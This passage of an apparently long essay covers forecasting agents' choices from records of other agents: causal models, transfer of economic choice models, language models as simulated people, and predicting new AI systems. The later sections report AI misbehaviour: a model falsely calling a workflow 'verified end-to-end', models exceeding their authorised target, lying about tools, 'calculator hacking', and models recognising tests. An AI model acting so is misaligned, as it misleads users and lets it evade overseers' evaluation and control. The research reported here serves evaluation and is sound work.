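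Later work relaxes the conditions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can pursue many goals, each involving a sequence of steps. The agent chooses between two goals, such as succeeding at most k times in 100 tries of an action, or succeeding more than k times. If it switches goals at around k = 70, it is acting as if the action works about 70% of the time. The longer the sequences an agent can handle, the more accurate the world model recovered from its choices must be. An agent that only aims at the next step need not have a model at all, and even perfect performance on such goals reveals nothing about how it expects the world to behave.

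*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good average performance on such bets, and allows agents that choose partly at random. The recovered model covers the effects of actions, but in general it can't be used to work out what would have happened otherwise. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

### When the records come from other agents

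Bellot and colleagues' condition for ruling out a decision depends only on what happens after each treatment, not on the system's own past choices. A grounded agent with a known goal would make the same choices in the original environment whichever of the possible models it had, so observing those choices doesn't help identify its model. Records of doctors' treatments could therefore be as useful as the system's own history, as long as they show the treatments' effects.

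As before, this requires overlap and no unrecorded influence on the doctors' choices. Suppose doctors gave each treatment to half the patients, and the results in each half matched those in the medical example. If a hidden impression may have guided the doctors, treatment 1's known successes among patients with Z = 1 fall from 0.4 to 0.2, because nobody knows how it would have worked on the half who didn't receive it. Treatment 0's known successes and failures are halved for the same reason. The smallest gaps fall to −0.7 in favour of treatment 1 and −0.9 in favour of treatment 0.

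The doctors' choices can themselves be informative if the doctors are robust. If they have treated many patients on the second drug with good results, and nearly always choose treatment 1, that is evidence that treatment 1 is better for those patients. Ceriscioli and Mohan identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment. A forecaster could use this to infer what the new system ought to do, but would also need evidence that the system knows what the doctors know to predict that it will do so.

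The doctors' records can't provide that evidence, because grounding depends on the new system's beliefs. There is good reason to think a system is grounded if it learned from randomised trials or by trying treatments itself, and less reason if it learned from other agents' demonstrations. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to accelerate in response to the movement of the car next to it instead of the green light. If the demonstrators always act on hidden intentions, a system can't separate the effects of their actions from the intentions behind them.

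Ghosh's remedy is to replace a share of the demonstrators' actions with random ones. In three simulated coordination tasks, the learned models became more accurate as this share grew. When the agents then switched to an adversarial policy, the models' error was up to a hundred times smaller. This suggests checking how much the source agents' choices varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If there was little such variation, a system trained on the agents' records may predict effects that don't exist.

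The forecaster also has to defend an assumption about the system's goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine a system trained to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that are always right during training. The system might learn to report whether code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. Both goals earn full marks in training, but they lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favour some agents over others that do equally well in training, it may produce an agent with either goal.

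They object that Bellot and colleagues consider only proxy goals that stay correlated with the intended goal when the environment changes. This seems slightly unfair, because the calculation for the medical system uses the correlation only in the original environment. But the forecaster still has to assume how strong that correlation is, because it can't be measured from records that don't include the system's real goal. Records of other agents help even less, because those agents had their own goals.

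Finally, the forecaster needs reason to think the system acts on its beliefs. Researchers have begun to test this for language models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find it useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and find that inferred beliefs generally predict outputs better for more capable models. This supports using the theory for the most advanced systems, though it doesn't show that they maximise expected utility exactly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) therefore checks language models' stated beliefs against a looser standard, which allows for some randomness and for preferences the observer can't see.

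A poor choice can come from a false belief, an unexpected preference or a failure to act on either. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a way to tell these apart, using 3,194 decisions that a language model made in a simple grid world where the best action is always known. The researchers estimate the model's beliefs from its internal activity, before and after it reasons, and compare them with its actions. This matters for prediction because Bellot and colleagues' relaxations cover false beliefs and proxy goals, but a system that often fails to act on its beliefs could choose a treatment that their bounds rule out.

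## Predicting people from other people and from language models

Fitting a model of choice to one group of people and testing it on another shows how much accuracy a forecaster loses even when the source and target agents are all human. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that machine learning now beats classic economic models at predicting bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty and people's future jobs and wages. But most such comparisons of risk models use training and test data from the same source. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, asked which kind of model better predicts people who were not in its training data.

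### Three measures of transfer

Andrews and colleagues call each source of data a domain. Here a domain is a group of experimental subjects, such as students at one university. Let f_T be a model fitted to data from group T, let S* be the data from a new group, and let e(f, S) be the error that model f makes on data S. The transfer error is

e(f_T, S*).

This number is hard to interpret alone, because some groups are harder to predict than others. The normalised transfer error therefore divides it by the lowest error that any of the competing methods achieves when fitted to the new group itself:

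e(f_T, S*) / min e(f*, S*), with the minimum over all methods.

Andrews and colleagues now call this ratio the transfer shortfall. The transfer deterioration divides by the error of the same method after refitting:

e(f_T, S*) / e(f*, S*), where f* is the same method fitted to S*.

Suppose a model fitted to French subjects misses Peruvian subjects' answers by $6. Refitted to the Peruvians, it would miss by $4, and the best competing method fitted to them would miss by $3. The normalised transfer error is 6/3 = 2, and the transfer deterioration is 6/4 = 1.5. A consistently bad model can have low transfer deterioration, because refitting it doesn't help much.

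### How groups of people value lotteries

The data come from 44 groups of subjects in 14 economics papers, with 72 to 8,906 observations per group. In each observation, a person reports the sure amount of money they consider as good as a lottery with two possible prizes (the lottery's certainty equivalent). For example, someone might value a 50% chance of $10 at $3.

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic models with two general-purpose learning methods. The first economic model is expected utility with a single parameter for aversion to risk. The second is cumulative prospect theory, which also lets people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. Its value for a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise is

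w(p)·v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))·v(z₂), with w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

where v is the value of money and w(p) is the weight a person gives to the probability p. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 9%, as it might for someone who buys lottery tickets.

One learning method is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups with yes-or-no questions about their prizes and probabilities, and predicts the average answer for lotteries in the same group. The other, kernel regression, bases its predictions on similar lotteries in the data.

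Within a single group, the learning methods did slightly better. Each learning method beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups on answers left out of the fitting. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times the random forest's.

The ranking changed when Andrews and colleagues fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. There are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to choose the two groups. The table gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results:

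| Method | Transfer error | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

In their best transfers, the random forest and prospect theory both come within 2% of the best achievable error, but the forest can fail much more badly. In one transfer out of twenty, its error is more than 6.42 times the best achievable, compared with 2.62 times for prospect theory. The forest had the lower transfer error in about 35% of cases, but it was rarely much better than prospect theory and once did about 33 times worse. A forecaster who gets only one attempt may care more about the bad cases than about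 the typical one.

The gap narrowed when the methods were trained on three groups instead of one, though the economic models still did better. Andrews and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Michael Gechter and others, in which structural models produced better recommendations than learning methods about cash payments to families in new places. That result fits the success of the PROGRESA forecast.

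### Why the learning methods failed

Andrews and colleagues tested whether the forest's problem was that it had learned quirks of the first group, such as a fondness for prizes containing the digit 8. They used a study of 30 countries that accounts for 30 of the 44 groups. Subjects in 29 countries valued the same 28 lotteries, and those in the other country valued 24 of them. If the problem was learning the quirks of particular people, the forest should also have done badly when moved between these countries. Instead, the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable across the methods, and the forest's normalised errors were much closer to prospect theory's than before.

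They then reversed the test by pooling the subjects from all 30 countries and treating each of the 24 shared lotteries as a separate domain, so that each method had to learn from one lottery and predict the others. The economic models' advantage was even larger than in the original comparison. The forest, which had generalized to new people, did not generalize to new lotteries.

Suppose a decision tree and an expected utility model both learn from one fact, that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Both predict that another group will also value this lottery at $3. For a lottery that pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, the tree still predicts $3, although nobody should accept $3 for a lottery that pays at least $10. The expected utility model applies the risk aversion it learned from the first lottery and predicts just under $11. A random forest trained on more data makes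 subtler mistakes, but it too can only average the answers in its training data.

The lotteries alone also largely predict when the forest will fail. In three of the 44 groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the methods learned from one of these groups, the forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for the other groups.

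Prospect theory links one lottery to another through the value of money and the weight of probabilities. Its success comes from this link rather than from rigidity, since its four parameters let it imitate many ways of valuing two-prize lotteries. McFadden's forecast for BART relied on a similar link, because it scored a new train by its time and cost. Prospect theory's link works when the people in the new group also weigh prizes and probabilities roughly as the theory describes, and all 44 groups consisted of people.

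### When the next group is not a random draw

The ranges in the table are also forecasts. If a method learns from one of the 44 groups, chosen at random, its error on a new group will fall within the range with a probability of at least

(2 × 0.95 − 1) × (44 − 1)/(44 + 1) = 0.86.

This guarantee requires the domains to be exchangeable, as if all 45 groups were random draws from one large collection. The groups may differ in any way, as long as nobody could have said beforehand that the new group would be the unusual one. A forecaster who replaces people with software knows beforehand which group is unusual, so the guarantee does not apply.

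Andrews and colleagues do relax the assumption, by letting any given set of data be at most Γ times more or less likely to come from the new source than from the old one. They widen the range to allow for this, and the guaranteed probability becomes 0.9 × 43/(44 + Γ²), which is 73% for Γ = 3 and 27% for Γ = 10. They also show that prospect theory's worst-case limit stays below the forest's however large Γ is. That comparison only reweights the 44 human groups, though, so it covers a new group that resembles the more unusual people in the data but not an agent that resembles none of them.

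A program that values every lottery at its average payout always values a 1% chance of $100 at exactly $1. No group of people gives answers like that, so no useful Γ exists. If people value money in proportion to its amount and give a 1% chance the 9% weight in the earlier example, prospect theory predicts that they value the same lottery at about $9. A forecaster who applied that prediction to the program would be too high by a factor of nine, and could not detect the error from the 44 groups.

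In the 2023 version of *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts of new policies, such as the one for BART, seem unlikely to meet the assumption either, since the periods before and after a change differ. They add that the method still works if a forecaster has many pairs of before-and-after periods and each pair is a random draw. For a new kind of agent, this would mean collecting past cases in which one kind of decision-maker replaced another, and measuring how well records of the old one's choices predicted the new one's. The number of cases would then matter more than the number of choices recorded in each.

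### People as users of simple rules

Expected utility and prospect theory both describe a person as calculating a value for each option. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) instead describes people as switching between twelve simple rules, such as choosing the lottery with the higher minimum prize, the higher maximum prize or the better most likely outcome. Others are based on the most striking difference between the lotteries, or on avoiding regret or disappointment. Two "attention" rules are always choosing the left option and always choosing the right one.

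The rules themselves have no adjustable parameters. The model learns only how much weight q_f each rule f gets, based on twelve features of the choice, such as the gap between the lotteries' average payouts. A rule abstains if it can't rank the two options. The predicted probability of choosing the left option is then

P(left) = Σ q_f over the rules that favour left / Σ q_f over the rules that don't abstain.

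Suppose the left option is a sure $5 and the right one is a 40% chance of $20. The minimum rule and the most-likely-outcome rule favour the $5, while the maximum rule favours the gamble. If these were the only rules and had weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the model would predict an even split. A choice with more complicated lotteries would have different weights.

Seror fitted the model to choices13k, a large online dataset, using 9,831 choices between pairs of lotteries. He then froze it and tested it on CPC18, a separate dataset with 686 people and 180 pairs of lotteries. The rivals were neural networks from the 2021 study that introduced choices13k. Some of them learn a utility function but keep the structure of an economic theory. A "context-dependent" network goes straight from the description of both lotteries to a probability, and a "mixture of theories" chooses between several utility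 and probability-weighting functions depending on the lotteries. The errors below are mean squared differences between the predicted and actual share of people choosing an option:

| Model | Error on unseen choices13k problems | Error on CPC18 | Typical miss on CPC18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Rule Model | 0.0117 | 0.0148 | 12 percentage points |
| Context-dependent network | 0.0134 | 0.0173 | 13 points |
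| Neural expected utility | 0.0222 | 0.0318 | 18 points |
| Neural cumulative prospect theory | 0.0215 | 0.0319 | 18 points |
| Mixture of theories | 0.0114 | 0.0943 | 31 points |

The mixture of theories was the best of these models on the original data and by far the worst on the new data. When Seror shuffled the data so that choices were unrelated to the lotteries, the mixture could still fit much of the noise, while the Random Rule Model fit it no better than a constant guess. This supports his explanation that much of the mixture's advantage was specific to the first dataset. But the drop is suspiciously large, since on individual choices in CPC18 the mixture scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. It also ran in separate software from the other models, so somebody should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about this type of model.

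The ranking differs from the lottery study's. A flexible network with no economic theory built in came second, ahead of the networks built around expected utility and prospect theory. It was trained on thousands of different pairs of lotteries, whereas the forest in the earlier study was sometimes trained on only one or two lotteries. A flexible model may transfer well if its training data cover the kinds of choices it has to predict. Gradient-boosted trees, another flexible method, had a lower error than the mixture on choices13k (0.0096), but Seror's table of results for CPC18 doesn't include them.

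Good predictions don't show that people use these rules. The two attention rules carry 54% of the total weight. Seror attributes this mainly to inattention among online participants, but allows that the two rules may also absorb errors left by the others. With only those two rules, the model would amount to a logistic regression on the twelve features, including the gap in average payout, so some of the apparent inattention could be people picking the lottery that pays more on average. Removing both rules raises the error on choices13k to 0.0201. A second way of estimating the weights cuts the share of the "always left" rule from 28% to 11%, and a statistical test rejects the assumed relation between features and weights for most rules.

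The data also combine many people's choices, so they can't show whether each person switches between rules or different people stick to different ones. The distinction makes no difference when predicting another large group of people, but it matters a lot when predicting a single agent, which might follow one rule throughout.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers now ask a language model what people would do, instead of using records of people's behaviour. They describe a person and an experiment in a prompt, and treat the model's answers as those of a simulated participant. The model is the source agent and people are the targets. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but it doesn't reach its answers the way a person does.

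The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They took Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 people and over ten million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't seen better than existing psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story from spaceships to flying carpets, or gave participants three options where the training data had only two.

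Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on an artificial agent that decides differently from people. In simple economic games, Centaur predicted 64% of people's responses but only 35% of the agent's. They found this reassuring because human participants had struggled to predict the agent too. For someone forecasting a new AI system, though, the result is a warning that a model can predict people well and other agents poorly.

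Critics have questioned whether Centaur simulates even people well. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, accept that it predicts choices accurately, but find that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from human behaviour. Centaur can use a person's earlier choices to predict their next one, but when it generates behaviour, it has only its own earlier choices to use. The driving system that learned to brake when the brake light was on failed because of the same difference.

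Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur with altered instructions. In one test, they replaced the task description with an order to give one particular answer every time. A cooperative person would obey, but Centaur often still predicted the answers that people had given under the original instructions. It generally predicted best with the original instructions, so they had some effect, but it seems to have relied heavily on other patterns in the transcripts.

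*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Manning and Horton wrote instructions for language models based on theories of how people reason in games, and used human data from a few related games to select and adjust the simulated players. They then defined a population of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had people play them. On average, the simulated players predicted people's first moves better than game-theoretic equilibria, language models without the adjustments, and a standard model in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Because the games were new, the models could not have memorised the results.

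Predicting particular individuals has gone less well. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, gave language models extensive information about members of a US survey panel, including their earlier answers, and asked the models to respond as those people would. In 19 studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between the simulated and real answers averaged about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones. Detailed personal information helped the models tell people apart but did not substantially improve their predictions of the population's average answers.

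### Why matching answers is not enough

Companies and governments often want simulated people in order to learn what would happen if they changed something, such as a price. A model that reproduces people's average answers can still be wrong about the effect of such a change.

Suppose a café wants to know how the price of a coffee affects sales. Half of all cafés are basic and half are smart, and people buy more readily in smart ones:

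| Café | Share who buy at $2 | Share who buy at $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 20% |
| Smart | 80% | 50% |

An experiment that sets prices at random would find that 65% of people buy at $2 and 35% at $4. Suppose a language model is instead asked to imagine a customer who sees a coffee at one of these prices, with no description of the café. In the text the model learned from, $2 coffees mostly appear in basic cafés and $4 coffees in smart ones. If it imagines the matching kind of café 90% of the time, its simulated customers buy 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53% of the time at $2, and 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 50% = 47% of the time at $4.

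The average over the two prices is 50% in both the experiment and the simulation. If real cafés set their prices in the same pattern, the simulation also matches the sales records at each price. But it predicts that the café will lose 6 percentage points of its customers if it doubles the price, when the true figure is 30. The model supplied P(y | d) when the café needed P(y | do(d)), just as the doctors' records did for the hospital.

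Gui and Toubia (2023) describe this problem in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. Changing the price in a prompt also changes what the model assumes about things the prompt leaves out. They compared simulated demand with a real experiment on 40 products and found that this could produce implausible results. Adding more details to the prompt can hold those things fixed, but it can also make the simulated customer focus unnaturally on them. They propose telling the model how the experiment works, including that the price varies at random, which improved the simulations for every model they tested.

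Language models sometimes predict the effects of interventions well. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Its predictions of 476 treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and the correlation was just as high for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. In such experiments people typically read a short text and then answer questions, so the prompt can contain nearly everything a participant sees, and the model has less to fill in than it did with the café's question. A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size. If a simulation doubled every effect, the correlation would still be perfect, but a government relying on it would expect twice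 the actual benefit from every policy.

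## Predicting AI systems from people and from earlier AI systems

People new to an AI system usually ask it a few questions and decide from the answers what else to trust it with. They judge new colleagues the same way, which works because human skills tend to occur in familiar combinations. For example, an accountant who can explain a tax treaty can also add up a column of figures. An AI system reaches its answers differently, so its skills may occur in different combinations.

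Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such judgements the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing the model's answer to question x′.

In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose there are 100 questions on each of these three subjects. A user who sees what the first model can do gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it makes no mistakes. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions, of which it gets a third wrong. The second model therefore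 has a higher error rate in use, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

The stronger model still gives twice as many right answers, so the user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does, unless one of them gets everything right or everything wrong. The reversal happens when people give the weaker model questions it can answer and the stronger one some that it can't.

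To measure how people generalize, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. People mostly didn't revise when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision. BERT, a small language model trained on these judgements, could predict fairly well when people would revise. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

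Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. If b is the belief that the model will answer correctly, a question adds b to the score when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong, and they rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α suits a more cautious user. With α = 1 the user relies on the model when b is above 50%, and with α = 99 only when b is above 99%. Three of the eight models scored as follows:

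| Model | User requires 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models in the first column and the worst in the last. In the last column, nearly all the weight is on questions that the model got wrong, so the score is roughly how much participants doubted, on average, that the model would answer those questions correctly. They gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions that the models got wrong. The gap in scores is small, though, for an average over 500 sampled pairs. Participants also didn't know which model they were judging, whereas real users usually do.

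These models are long out of date, and people may have learned to expect different things from AI since then. But current models still have uneven skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, quotes a report by the evaluation group METR, which tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In one session at Anthropic, it told a user that a rebuilt workflow was "verified end-to-end" when it had only run offline checks, and the workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. People who judged the model by its hardest successes would probably not expect such mistakes, though these cases don't measure what users expect.

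### Fitting models of choice to AI systems

A forecaster can use a formal model of choice instead of intuition, but a model fitted to people may fail to predict an artificial agent, as Centaur did. Smolin and Wilder therefore fit a choice model to language models' decisions. Their model infers a hidden belief from some of a language model's responses and uses that belief to predict others.

Suppose a language model should recommend a scan whenever it estimates that a patient's chance of having a tumour is above 30%. If it applies this threshold exactly, it recommends the scan every time at 35% and never at 25%. A noisier model might recommend it 60% of the time at 35% and 40% of the time at 25%. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models behaved like the noisy one, and that stronger models came progressively closer to acting on a threshold. A forecaster who assumed a strong model was as noisy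 as a weak one would therefore underestimate how consistently it acts.

They also fitted the choice model to decisions in two subject areas and tested it in a third, and did the same with three ways of presenting a problem. For less capable models, these predictions were significantly less accurate than predictions within a familiar setting. More capable models were more consistent across settings, so the forecaster needed less data from a new setting. In these tests, the source and target were the same language model in different circumstances.

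Predicting one language model from another is harder, even in the same circumstances. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Eight defected essentially every time, although many people cooperate in laboratory versions of this game. The oldest model, GPT-4o, chose more or less at random. The textbook assumption that players look after themselves and decide independently would therefore have predicted the models' choices well, while data on people would have predicted them poorly.

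The textbook assumption no longer held when Kundu and colleagues told the models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and still did so at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never above that. The researchers asked each question only ten times, but the difference between never and always cooperating is too large to be chance. The models had the same information, payoffs and instructions, but they reasoned differently about the other player. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, as causal decision theory recommends.

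Kundu and colleagues propose a new kind of equilibrium to describe the models that responded to similarity. Let b be the probability that the other player will change plans in the same way if you change yours. If b = 0, each player assumes the other's plan is fixed, as in ordinary game theory. If b = 1, the players are exact copies and choose whatever is best for both.

Take the two prisoners from earlier, who serve one year each if both stay silent, five each if both inform, and none and ten if only one informs. Suppose b = 0.4. If both plan to stay silent, a prisoner who switches to informing can expect

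0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2 years

instead of one, so neither switches. If both plan to inform, a prisoner who switches to silence can expect

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4 years

instead of five, so neither switches from this plan either. Both plans are stable whenever b is between 1/5 and 5/9. Below that range only informing is stable, and above it only silence is. Within the range, even a forecaster who knows b exactly has to find out which plan the players start from.

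Cooperation is harder to guarantee in larger groups, because the guarantee depends on everyone changing plans together. With four other players who are each 90% similar, the figure for all four together is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The language models were also much worse at cooperating on the basis of similarity when there were more than two players.

The models mostly responded to changes in the payoffs as the theory predicts, and they followed the theory more closely when they reasoned for longer. But some cooperated less when the score measured differences instead of similarities. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. A forecaster would need to know about these reactions to wording as well as the payoffs and b.

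### Agents that learned with copies of themselves

Some agents never receive a similarity score but act as if everyone were similar to them, because they have practised only with copies of themselves. Suppose a robot learns to pass others in a narrow corridor by practising with copies. Two robots avoid a collision if both step to their own left or both step to their own right, and the copies may settle on left. If the people in the building step to their own right 80% of the time, the robot will collide with them in 80% of encounters. A robot fitted to records of people would step right and collide in 20%. Both habits work equally well between copies, so the robot can't learn from more practice with copies which one people use.

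Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 with a version of Overcooked, a cooking video game in which two players share a small kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves played as if every partner would act as they did, and they did badly with people. Agents trained with a model of human players did better. The kitchen and the goal were the same with both kinds of partner, so the failure came from the difference in how the partners decided what to do. A high score with copies is therefore weak evidence of how well such an agent will do with people.

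### What trends across models can forecast

Developers usually have records of earlier AI systems as well as of people. How well these records predict a new system depends on whether the forecast is about a capability (what the system can do) or a tendency (what it does when it could do several things). Developers try to improve capabilities with each model, so capabilities often follow a trend. But they may reverse a tendency deliberately or change it by accident.

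Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a single capability score for each model. A straight line fitted the scores of its leading models well from Claude Opus 3 until Claude Mythos Preview, which scored clearly above the line. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview, and was above the line by a similar amount. Shifting the line up by the size of the first jump would have predicted Mythos 5's score well.

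Anthropic takes this as evidence that progress had not begun to compound, because compounding would have pushed Mythos 5 further from the line. But the uncertainty range for Mythos 5's score, 157.3 to 165.4, is much wider than the gap between the two models, so this one extra point can't firmly rule out a steeper trend. With only Mythos Preview's score, a forecaster could not have known whether to shift the line or change its slope.

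Trends also have to end when a test has a maximum score. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models judge philosophical arguments, keep their beliefs consistent and answer questions about decision theory. The leading models' combined scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. The best was 73.6, and the researchers put the practical maximum at about 91, partly because their human raters don't fully agree with each other. But Fable 5 already gets 98% of the decision theory questions right, so a straight line would soon predict more than 100% on those. Fable 5 is Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks but not on this index, so a forecaster who knows a model's general capability may get its ranking on a particular skill wrong.

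Scores that seem to measure a capability can also depend on tendencies. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved an average speedup of 51 times, while its successor, Opus 4.8, averaged 33 times. Opus 4.8's best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, but it typically stopped after one round of improvements and judged the result good enough. Its average was lower because it stopped earlier, and a forecast based on rising capability would have missed this drop.

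Test conditions also matter. Anthropic found that earlier runs of this test had used different processors. When it repeated them on one type, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42 to 61 times, although the model was the same. A trend fitted to the original figures would have mixed changes in the models with changes in the hardware.

### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

Tendencies can change abruptly between successive models. OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and tested whether they would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. A prediction that Astra would behave like Sol would have been wrong in nearly half the cases.

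A developer can instead run the new model on situations that the old one met in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted how often the replies contained each kind of misbehaviour. If c is a conversation up to that point and m is a kind of misbehaviour, the forecast is

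P*(m) = Σ P(c) · π*(m | c), summed over the conversations c.

The decision rule π* comes from the new model itself, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume that the new model behaves like the old one. Only P(c), the mix of conversations, comes from use of the old model. This is the same method as testing a hospital's new system on old charts, but Williams and colleagues could also check the forecast after the release.

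Their main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They revised the forecasts after the model's release in March 2026, but fixed them before looking at how it had behaved in use. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
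| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21 and wrong about the direction of the change. The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted a threefold increase.

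The method was best at detecting large changes. Williams and colleagues tested it on kinds of forbidden content whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in any of three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got only 7 right. But for the 20 rates of GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot and in only 3 of the 9 that didn't.

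Across all the releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence that the method can predict change, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to remain more common than rare ones from one release to the next. The results for large changes are more useful to a developer who wants to know what a new model will do differently.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. The model and the users' requests now matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, using the older conversations would have produced errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated replies differently from the real service, and say they have since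 fixed this.

Conventional tests are also easy to recognise as tests, which may matter more. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test. It flagged 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests, 5.4% from real use and 5.1% from the simulation. If a model can detect that it is in a test, it may behave differently there, and the developer then learns how it decides in tests rather than in real use.

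Simulating a model that acts on the world is harder, because it may edit files or contact other services, and letting an unreleased model do this could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the responses of software tools during coding tasks. A third model saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access.

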